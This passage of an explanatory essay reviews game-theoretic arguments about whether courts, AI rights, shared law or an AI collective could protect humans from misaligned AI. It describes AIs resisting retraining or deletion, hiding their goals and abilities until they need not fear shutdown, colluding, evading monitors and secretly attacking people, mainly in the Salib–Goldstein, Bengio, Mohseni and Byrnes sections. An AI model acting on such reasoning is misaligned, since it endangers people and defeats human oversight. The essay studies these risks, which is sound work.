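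Experiments in which people watch one stranger treat another unfairly support the same conclusion. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* reports that onlookers were more likely to help the victim than to punish the offender, as most other studies have found. Compensation makes the victim better off, but it discourages the next offence only if the offender has to pay it.

### Avoiding bullies without a protector

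People who can choose their company may not need a protector. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) modelled meetings between a host and a visitor who both want the same resource. If one is aggressive and the other gives way, the aggressor gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both give way, they share the resource and get 0.6 each. If both are aggressive and equally strong, neither gets anything.

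Simulated agents usually settle on a convention that prevents fights, such as hosts always giving way to visitors. A host who gives way gets a payoff of 0.4, and an agent that is a host half the time averages 0.7. Inequality can break the convention. If the stronger agent gets f when both are aggressive, then once f exceeds 0.4 the strongest agent does better by fighting its visitors. With 20 agents who met at random, the number of bullies grew as f increased. When f reached about 0.7, the convention collapsed, and the stronger half were always aggressive while the weaker half always gave way.

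When agents could choose whom to visit, they learned to avoid the bullies, and the convention survived among most of them however large f became. At most about a fifth of the agents were always aggressive. The weak didn't have to confront anyone or agree on a plan. If an agent's strength also depended on its past success, isolated bullies grew weaker. Other agents then became popular, grew strong, turned aggressive and lost their visitors too, so no agent stayed ahead in the long run.

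The weak are still not completely safe in this model, because an agent can refuse to visit a bully but cannot turn one away. The weakest agent receives visits from everyone stronger and tends to give way to them. Each bully does limited harm, because it makes only one visit per round and the host still gets 0.4. The model also assumes that resources come from the meetings themselves, as they might when people hunt together, and not from land that a bully could seize, so it does not fit the case of serfs, who could not choose whom they dealt with.

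The ability to move therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Punishers in Roos and colleagues' model need neighbours who stay, while weak agents in Foley and colleagues' model need to be able to avoid the strong. People in a settled village might have to rely on one another for protection, whereas nomads could often move away.

### Members and outsiders

All these animals and people were dealing with members of their own group and species. The Yerkes males shared an enclosure with the animals whose fights they stopped, and the !Kung who killed /Twi would have had to live with the consequences if they had left him alone. Coalitions can behave differently towards strangers. Boehm noted that they sometimes grow to include a whole community, which may then defend itself against predators or unite against a neighbouring group.

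Under Gavrilets's formula, a bystander has a reason to object even when a bully robs an outsider, because the bully's gain reduces the bystander's share of the group's offspring. If A, B and C have one unit each and A takes another from a stranger, C's share falls from 33 to 17 percent. C could try to stop A, but if strangers are easy to rob, C would do better to rob one too, which would raise its share to 44 percent.

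## The case that protective institutions can cover humans and AI

Humans and AI systems would be outsiders to each other in this sense. Writers who think protective institutions could still cover both look for arrangements under which even an AI that cares nothing about people would do better by leaving them alone. They do not count on powerful AIs to treat people as members of their group.

### Why a bargain might fail

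In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. He thinks three problems could prevent a peaceful deal.

First, the two sides may disagree about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war between humans and AI, and an AI may read the same evidence differently from a general. In Fearon's example, where each player loses $20 by fighting over $100, the players can agree as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 140 percent. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance, the total is 150 percent and they fight.

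The commitment problem also arises, because AI systems may gain power quickly as developers give them more data and computing power, or as the systems improve themselves. Goldstein would cap increases in AI capabilities, and Powell's test shows why a slower rise could help. In the earlier example, the strong party's fighting value jumped by 210 when the bargaining surplus was 100. If that value had risen by 70 in each of three periods while the surplus stayed at 100, each increase would have passed the test.

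The last is a shortage of focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Armies have sometimes stopped at a river or spared each other's cities. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare. Goldstein suggests giving them some territory, and perhaps a part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own.

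All this assumes that AI systems could act together. Goldstein thinks they might begin by going on strike at the companies they work for, then pool money and eventually pay for their own police forces to guard them against rogue humans and AIs. AIs might then set up a protector for themselves before anyone had set one up for people. But he leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. Such AIs might have as little reason to bargain with humans as people have to bargain with ants, which can do them almost no harm.

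### Why both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib look for a remedy in the law. They start from the fact that an AI system is legally its owner's property. The company that owns it can retrain or delete it, and the courts and police will back the company. For example, a company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80 percent. A capable system could foresee this and resist. It would also have a reason to disable anyone likely to help the company, which might mean most of humanity.

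In their model, humans and AIs are two players that can each attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

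If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have gotten 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order depends on how much an attacker can gain by surprise. If a successful attack brought only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and they could keep the peace as long as each trusted the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different game might fit better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

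Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider what the law could offer it instead, such as a basic right not to be deleted. Its owner could still make it work almost all the time. In their example, an AI that obeys such an owner gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

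This peace is fragile. If people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them. The right also doesn't always work. Suppose a successful attack brings 3,999, slightly less than before. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, humans still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, and there is no way to meet both needs. Humans also give something up by granting the right, so an AI has reason to expect them to revoke the right eventually.

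### What a court could enforce

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which corporations already have. At first, humans would be the strong party and AIs the weak one, and the courts would protect AIs from humans. Humans would become safer too, because AIs would have something to lose.

A court can enforce a sale between a human and an AI, but it could not enforce a promise by humans and AIs never to attack each other. If either side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue, and there might be no court. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, the buyer and seller each get 3 if both keep their word, but one who cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each expects to be cheated, so neither trades and each stays at 1. If a court makes a cheater pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, so both keep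 their word. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time without having to trust the buyer much.

One trade is worth 3 to each side and a war is worth 5,000 to the attacker, but trade can continue, whereas a war ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. In this argument, the court only makes small promises believable, while the value of future trade discourages war.

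Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But no number of trades would be enough for a sufficiently impatient party. If each trade is worth only a fraction d of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. A party trading once a day would therefore have to value next year's trade at 80 percent or more of this year's, and a party trading once a week at about 97 percent or more. Larger trades would lower these thresholds.

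Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome also requires repeated trade with no known end. If both sides knew that only a hundred trades were left, worth 300 in all, each would do better by attacking. Both would foresee this, so neither would want to wait for the last hundred trades before attacking.

Even when trade is worth more than war, a party that fears an attack may strike first, because it gets nothing if it stays peaceful and the other side attacks. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a party should attack once it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If trade is worth 14,000, that threshold rises to 90 percent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights early would help show AIs that humans intend to trade, and they would rather grant them too early than too late.

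They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the participants were chosen at random. But both studies involved only humans, and none of the groups could do without human labour.

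### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein say their argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell. They think this could take a long time to happen, even if AIs become better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in doing taxes, even though the lawyer is faster.

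An AI could hire people for the same reason. Suppose it wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Running repair robots would use computing time that could go to finding primes, so it might pay people to look after its servers instead. But if it is short of energy, people are using what it needs most, and it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. What happens to people may therefore depend more on which resource the AI lacks than on how intelligent it is.

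An AI might also become so powerful that it could win a war at almost no risk and would have no use for human help. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference to such a system: "We are dead either way." They expect rights to matter for AIs of intermediate power, which could do humans great harm but would risk a lot by trying.

An AI of intermediate power might use its earnings from trade to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, become overwhelmingly powerful, and attack later with a better chance of success. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or access to markets if it improved itself without human oversight, and it would have to disclose how it used its computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer it had brought the AI to escaping control, even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone.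 Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves.

AIs might doubt that courts were fair, since the judges would be human, whereas Genoa's clans accepted a podestà partly because he belonged to neither of them. But Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. They attribute this restraint to the value of doing business with foreigners, so it may end if that business does.

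### A law that AIs need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that humans should worry less about whether future AIs share their values and more about whether both rely on the same law. He argued that shared law would give AIs a reason to respect people's rights even after people stop being useful. People can trade every day with strangers whose beliefs they would dislike, because they have a peaceful way to settle disputes.

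Hanson compared a world of far more capable AIs to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. The retiree has few skills to sell there. She mainly needs the locals to respect her savings, and they can do that without sharing her tastes. They have a reason to do so if the same law protects their own savings and robbing her would make them less sure of that protection.

Even if AIs didn't need humans, they would therefore have a reason to leave them alone, because they would still need one another. Suppose the law is worth 10,000 to a group of AIs, and they could gain 100 by seizing everything people own. They would leave people alone if the seizure raised the chance of the law collapsing by more than one percentage point.

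But AIs might be able to rob humans without endangering the law at all. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses, and English property law kept working for other people. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if AIs would find it hard to tell where such an exception would stop, because an AI that could be next has much more reason to defend the law than one that is certain it will always be protected.

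### When no human court is strong enough

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) considers a misaligned superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson asks when the superintelligence would refrain from taking everything, using a series of games in which people have less and less power.

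In the first game, people have a government that can punish theft with fines or by limiting the superintelligence's electricity and computing power. The superintelligence will trade if it expects punishment, because it would lose more from the punishment than it would save by not paying. But people will punish it only if they lose less by punishing than they lose from the theft. If they lose 60 from a theft and would lose 40 by punishing it, they punish, so the superintelligence trades. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they put up with the theft, so the superintelligence steals. Thompson calls the government a third party, although in the game it acts for the humans.

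In the second game, the superintelligence is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas and people can move to them. It can steal everything or skim off a smaller amount each year. Suppose that stealing everything brings it S in the first year and s in each later year, because some people leave, while skimming brings it T every year. If δ is the weight it puts on next year's income (b in the earlier example of a ruler), it skims when

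T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + sδ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 50 and s is 20, δ must be at least 0.625. If fewer people can leave and s rises to 45, δ must be at least 0.91. Good escape routes can therefore restrain a fairly impatient superintelligence. Its rivals never defend anyone, and people benefit only because the rivals would take less from newcomers. Thompson also assumes that the rivals cannot rob one another's areas, which rules out the wars that used up the gains from protection in Konrad and Skaperdas's model.

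In the third game, people have no moves and nowhere to go, perhaps because there is only one superintelligence or because several have colluded. But if the superintelligence takes everything, people have less reason to produce zinc, so it has what Olson called an encompassing interest in leaving them some. The condition is the same as in the second game, except that s is now low because people produce less.

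Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it could keep backup copies of itself and would have no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this design could make a powerful AI more destructive, because it would have no reason to spare people for later. He accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, but expects it to feed them and treat their illnesses if that made them more productive.

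The fourth game is played only once, so the superintelligence wouldn't lose future income by stealing from people. People move first, and can either build up a large stock of zinc or produce only enough for themselves. The superintelligence would steal a large stock, so they produce very little. It can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay them now for zinc they will make later.

Suppose that ignoring people is worth 30 to the superintelligence, because it can spend its time on something else. Buying zinc would be worth 40 if the zinc arrived at once, but the superintelligence has to wait for it. It pays in advance if it values the later zinc at 30 or more, so its discount factor for the wait must be at least 30/40, or 0.75. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

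Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's 2007 study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Armed middlemen travelled inland to get goods such as ivory and rubber, and were strong enough to rob the villages that supplied them. Villagers kept little on hand, so a middleman who wanted more had to pay first and come back later. The villagers' promise to produce the goods was believable because the middleman could take what they had if they kept the payment and produced nothing, so neither side needed a court to enforce the deal.

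Unlike a passing caravan, a superintelligence might be able to stay and force people to work, or take back what it had given them in trade. People would be safer if it gave them something it could not easily take back, such as knowledge of how to cure a disease.

Only the first two games contain anything like a third party:

| What people can do | When the superintelligence holds back | Third party |
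|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Punishment outweighs what it saves by stealing, and costs people less than the theft | A human government |
| Move to a rival | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | Rivals, which offer an alternative but do not intervene |
| Nothing | The same condition, with s low because people produce less | None |
| Produce little until it pays | It values later zinc at least as much as ignoring people | None |

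Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. This holds in his games because he assumes that T is larger than s, that is, the superintelligence earns less after robbing people than it would by continuing to take a share. Critics who expect it to do better without people reject that assumption, and if they are right, its patience will not protect people.

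### A collective of AIs as protector

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to make AIs more dangerous even if many developers build them carefully. Companies will copy the systems that earn the most and drop the rest. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and will tend to do better, so more companies will use AIs like it. Because developers can copy and change software quickly, selection that would take many human generations could happen within a few years or less.

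Suppose a law-abiding AI earns its owner 100, and a rule-breaking one earns 110 but loses everything if caught. The owner does better with the rule-breaker unless the chance of being caught is above about 9 percent. Human inspectors may not reach that rate if AIs hide what they are doing or act too fast to follow.

Hendrycks proposes, among other institutions, an "AI Leviathan", a collective of AIs that restrains dangerous ones. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a state powerful enough to stop its subjects from attacking one another. The collective would resemble Boehm's bands of hunter-gatherers, whose members could jointly control a bully too strong for any one of them. It could also act as fast as the systems it watched. Its members would intervene, unlike Thompson's rivals, so people who could not move would also have some protection.

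The AIs in the collective would be subject to the same selection as other AIs. If guarding people takes computing power, an AI that neglects the work can use more of it for whatever makes companies want to copy it. Someone would have to reward the guards enough to outweigh this advantage, or prevent companies from replacing them with cheaper systems.

The guards might also share a weakness. If ten of them each miss 20 percent of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss about one attack in ten million. If they are copies of one system with the same blind spot, all ten will miss the same 20 percent. Using different systems reduces this risk, but it may make it harder to give them all a lasting reason to protect humans.

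Like any strong protector, the collective might seize power itself, or accept a share of what another AI took from humans. People could try to keep an off switch, but a dangerous AI that gained control of it could remove the protector. The collective also has to be in place before a dangerous AI can defeat it, but its builders may not know by then how its members will behave once they are strong enough to protect people.

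## The case that they will fail against much more capable AI

Hanson expected AIs to leave people's property alone because they would need the same law for themselves. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi makes a newer version of the argument. He would bring AIs into the human system of property so that they come to rely on it. He expects they would then not rob or kill people, because that would undermine a system they valued. Critics accept that powerful AIs might want property law, but doubt that it would have to cover humans.

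### Law without humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two AIs could agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating a trade first. Their agreement would not have to recognize humans as the owners of most of the Earth's resources if humans could not put up much of a fight.

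Hanson thinks an AI that robbed people would make other AIs worry that they could be next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. Human law protects animals only where people happen to care about them, as with pets and some ecosystems. Nobody respected the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently people often ignored those of other human cultures.

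In the earlier example, AIs left people alone only because robbing them would have put the law at risk. If AIs regard humans the way people regard hens, robbing humans doesn't add that risk, so the AIs take what people own.

AIs may also have better ways to judge one another than watching how each treats the weak. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly supervise the building of another AI that both trust. People could not take part in such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

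To show what would happen to human property, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city that mice legally own. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey, and to use most of the city's property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They think one can predict this without knowing when the laws will change or what will replace them, because the mice cannot enforce the laws and the humans can ignore them.

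Unlike mice, humans can notice when someone has cheated them, and they will write the first laws and train the first AIs. Human law also protects babies, who are no better than mice at enforcing it. But babies have adults who care about them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing AIs that do not care about humans.

They also doubt that there will be several AIs of comparable ability. One AI might use an early breakthrough to dominate the others, or several might merge or build a joint successor. An AI without rivals would not need property law.

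### Bargains and the balance of power

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors doubt that a bargain with a far stronger AI would last. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each expects to be destroyed if it attacks. If one could destroy the other without retaliation, it would no longer face the threat that kept it peaceful. In the deterrence condition, C and L would both fall to nearly zero.

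Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about AIs that try to preserve themselves. An AI might do this because it can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. While such an AI was too weak to take over, it might honour a mutually beneficial deal, and it would have a reason to hide its goals. It could then work to end its dependence on humans and make sure humans could never switch it off. Salib and Goldstein expect the value of future trade to discourage an attack, but this AI would be working towards a time when it no longer needed to trade.

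A predator suffers if its prey die out, so some unequal relationships between species last. Bengio and colleagues think an invasive species is a better comparison for AI, because developers are designing AI to do what people do. An invasive species that competes with a native species for food and space may not need it, and the native species often ends up with a smaller place in the ecosystem, if it survives. Humans have also driven many species to extinction without intending to.

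These comparisons show that a stronger species can do great harm without malice. They are weaker evidence of what an AI would want, because evolution produced the invaders, while people will choose how to train AI. Bengio and colleagues, for example, propose building AI that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. They also propose not building superintelligent agents until someone knows how to make them safe.

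### Institutions that needed people

People might lose their protection even if no AI ever attacked them or planned to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people partly because they could not run without them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also by being necessary. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people.

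Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey orders, and has to worry about revolt. AI could remove each kind of dependence. A government could tax the profits of AI companies and use autonomous weapons and automated officials in place of soldiers and staff. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws that had become too complex for people to follow. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes.

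Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on human work. A repressive law would be worth 5 to the rulers but would make people work 10 percent less. The government would lose 7 in taxes, so the rulers have a reason to reject the law. If only 10 of the 100 came from taxes on human work, the government would lose 1, and the rulers would gain by passing the law. The rulers could be just as selfish in both cases, but in the second they have less of what Olson called an encompassing interest.

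People may not be able to rely on one institution to protect them from another. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. And countries and companies that kept humans in charge might lose out to those that did not.

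*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might vote to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to coordinate in time, because the companies that gained from AI would spend money to oppose such limits. Their argument describes what institutions would have an incentive to do, but does not establish how fast they would do it.

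### How much leverage people would need

In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni quantifies the leverage people would need for a bargain with AI to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a stricter test than peace, since a weak party may accept a peaceful bargain and still be worse off than if it had never met the strong one.

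In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. The result depends on three quantities:

- **x_h** is the share that humans need to be as well off as before AI. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, x_h is 0.1 if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands.
- **θ** (theta) is the AI's independence from humans, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without their labour, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it does not need them.
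- **γ** (gamma) is what the AI would lose in a conflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce with all the resources.

Now consider an AI that does not care about humans. If it leaves them a share x and they keep it fully productive, it produces 1 − x of its maximum. If bargaining fails, it can take everything, but it produces only θ and loses γ. It prefers the bargain if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ + γ. It will therefore leave humans the share they need only if

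x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is the most that the AI would give up to avoid a breakdown. It combines what human cooperation adds to the AI's output (1 − θ) with the losses from a conflict (γ). The AI's capability does not appear by itself, because doubling what the AI can do with each unit of resources doubles its output with or without a bargain.

| Independence (θ) | Cost of conflict (γ) | Most the AI would leave | Share humans need (x_h) | Can humans get it? |
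|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Possibly |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Possibly |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.01 | Possibly |

When θ is 0.95, humans add 5 percent to the AI's output, so the AI will leave them at most 5 percent, which is half of what they need. A protector that could impose a loss of 10 percent would raise that limit to 15 percent, which is enough. If the protector had only an even chance of acting, it would need to threaten a loss of 20 percent to have the same effect.

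When θ is 1, humans add nothing, and γ has to exceed 0.1 by itself. Suppose the protector can do damage worth 0.15. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the protector gets no stronger, the same damage is worth only 0.015, and humans again fall short of the 0.1 threshold.

In the last row, the same growth also makes resources ten times more productive in human hands. Humans would then need only 1 percent, which the weakened protector could still secure. Whether a more capable AI defeats the protector therefore depends on whether the protector's leverage falls faster than the share people need. Mohseni doubts that this share can keep falling, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

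Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose the AI can produce nothing without humans, but humans will keep working for a 5 percent share and would lose half of their former welfare in a breakdown. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only the 5 percent. If x_h is 0.1, their payoff in the model would be 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI.

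Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values, with no protector and an AI that did not care about people. A bargain that left both sides better off was possible in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they are not estimates of what will happen.

The model also limits what comparative advantage can do for people. An AI might hire people to look after its servers, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but if their work adds 2 percent to its output, it will not pay them more than that, and they may need 10 percent. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise pay only as far as the value of the work.

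A protector can make up for humans' weakness, but the AI would then be making concessions to avoid a conflict, and it would do better if humans and their protector did not exist. It would therefore have a lasting reason to weaken the protector.

### Promises made before power shifts

Mohseni also models Fearon's commitment problem, in a version where humans can halt AI development instead of going to war. Suppose humans get 40 and the AI gets 60 today. If development continues, the total will rise to 1,000, but the AI will be strong enough to leave humans only 20, so humans do better by halting development and keeping their 40. Both sides would prefer to continue and split the 1,000 so that humans got 100 and the AI got 900. The AI could promise this split, but it would later gain 80 by breaking its promise.

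Mohseni proved that if the AI could bind itself to a future share, humans would halt development only when no future division could make one side better off without hurting the other. In the example, a guarantor could make the AI's promise believable by threatening it with a loss of more than 80, which is 8 percent of the later total but more than everything the AI gets today. The guarantor would have to become much stronger as the AI grew, and keep control of that strength even if the AI learned to outwit it.

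The timing of the agreement also matters. If people wait until the AI is stronger, they will negotiate from a worse position, so Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt development. People would also have to know when to halt, which is difficult if a capable AI can gain by hiding its abilities.

An AI that cares somewhat about people may not solve the problem. Mohseni gives the AI's care a weight from 0, where it values only its own goal, to 1, where it values only human welfare. In his example, which covers many possible levels of future independence and bargaining power, humans halted development wastefully in 65 percent of futures when the weight was 0. That share rose to 86 percent at a weight of 0.8, because the AI was already treating people well and they had more to lose by continuing. It fell to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

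### Who enforces the law

Salib and Goldstein rely on courts, and Hendrycks on a collective of AIs. Mohseni accepts that institutions can protect a weak party by giving the strong one something to lose from conflict, but he objects to expecting laws to keep working after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces such a law, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the AI's own design makes it obey, the constraint is a form of alignment. If AI remains an obedient tool, everyone else depends on the people who control it. He concludes that binding institutions only shift the alignment question to whoever enforces them.

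The enforcer's care for people would also have to survive competition. An AI that leaves people 10 percent of its resources has less to grow with than one that leaves them nothing. In Mohseni's model, uncaring AIs spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring AIs give up. If that share is 10 percent and monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs, the penalty has to be at least 20 percent of a caught AI's resources. If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as uncaring AIs spread.

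But an enforcer can protect people without caring about them. Genoa's podestà defended the weaker clan because he wanted his wage, and the strongest thief in Anderlini and colleagues' model protected the weakest agent because robbers were the most profitable to rob. An AI might have a similar reason to defend humans. Mohseni's leverage condition does not rule this out, because it treats all AIs as one party and so does not cover an enforcer with separate interests. However, the AI's reason would have to last. The podestà needed someone to pay him, and he defended a clan only if it could fight for itself.

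### How much depends on the assumptions

The leverage condition assumes that the AI always gains something from more resources. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips might make them without needing the land people live on. It could leave people alone even if it did not care about them and they had no leverage.

Mohseni's claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned needs a stronger assumption, which he calls insatiable goals. The value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to humans, must grow without limit as the AI becomes more capable. If x_h is 0.1 and people have no leverage left, the weight the AI puts on human welfare must be at least 0.61 when its capability is 10, 0.94 when it is 100, and 0.99 when it is 1,000. These numbers mean little because they depend on how one measures each side's payoff, but under this assumption the required weight approaches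 1 whatever the units.

In Mohseni's simulations, 42 percent of combinations required a weight of 0.9 or more with the assumption, and none did without it. Mohseni points to the argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but nobody has shown that future AIs will have such goals. He adds that even an AI with modest goals might resist correction, because correction could stop it from achieving them. People who want to remain able to correct AI would therefore still need it to care about them to some degree.

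Mohseni also assumes, without proof, that AI will need people less as it improves. He notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Some unequal partnerships in nature have lasted much longer, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, the structures that supply most cells with energy. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. Economists have suggested that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case θ need not reach 1.

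The AI's losses from a conflict might not shrink either. A protector that can destroy a fixed number of machines matters less as the AI builds more of them. But one that can cut off half of the AI's electricity would still reduce its output by roughly half, however productive it becomes, until it finds another supply. Control of computing could work the same way, though Mohseni warns that it would give leverage only to the people who held it.

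Treating AI as one party may be the assumption most open to dispute. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks unaligned AIs will more likely seek legal rights, get jobs and pursue their goals through existing institutions. If so, an AI that attacked people might have to fight other AIs as well as humans. But if AIs could agree to take what humans own, it would be accurate enough to treat them as one party, as Mohseni does.

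### Whether an AI would have a reason to harm people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett proposes giving AIs legal rights, and in the comments he answers the worry that AIs would turn on people who had become useless. He thinks that as humans lost influence, harming them would become easier but also less important. Hunter-gatherers almost never stand in the way of anyone's goals today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them. In the same way, an AI would have less reason to fight humans once they no longer controlled much.

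This is a good reply to the fear that AIs would attack people to remove a threat, but a weaker one to the fear that they would want people's resources. As people's share of the world shrinks, an AI could gain less by robbing them. But it would compare that gain with what it would lose by attacking, not with everything it already has. If an AI with 10,000 units of resources could take 10 from people and lose 1 in the attack, it would still gain 9. It might have something better to do, as in Thompson's game where the superintelligence can ignore people, but an AI that can copy itself may be able to do both. Similarly, farmers and ranchers now occupy much of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived.

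Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. He adds that an AI could make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Barnett expects AIs to treat people better than people treat wild animals, for three reasons. People can negotiate and keep agreements even if their work is worth little. They might also upgrade themselves, for example by moving their minds onto computers. And AIs might develop a norm against harming less capable agents, because newer AIs will eventually surpass them too. People similarly have a reason to protect the elderly, because they expect to grow old.

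The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that such norms work among humans because nearly everyone wants to follow them and helps punish the few who do not. If AIs lacked this motive, the police and judges among them would also act in their own interest. Barnett had already argued that people learned to respect property and contracts because these solved practical problems, and that AIs with similar problems should learn the same habits. Even if he is right, AIs would need those habits only towards agents who could cause them similar problems.

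Byrnes also questioned how much comfort people should take from Fearon's result that two sides can usually find a deal they prefer to fighting. An AI might profit from secretly releasing a deadly virus but be unable to threaten this openly. In his example, the AI would double its wealth if it got away with the attack, and would have a 40 percent chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. If AIs could make open threats, the deal would be extortion. The terms would get worse for people as AIs had less to lose from war and people had less to offer, until AIs offered only a painless death in return for not resisting.

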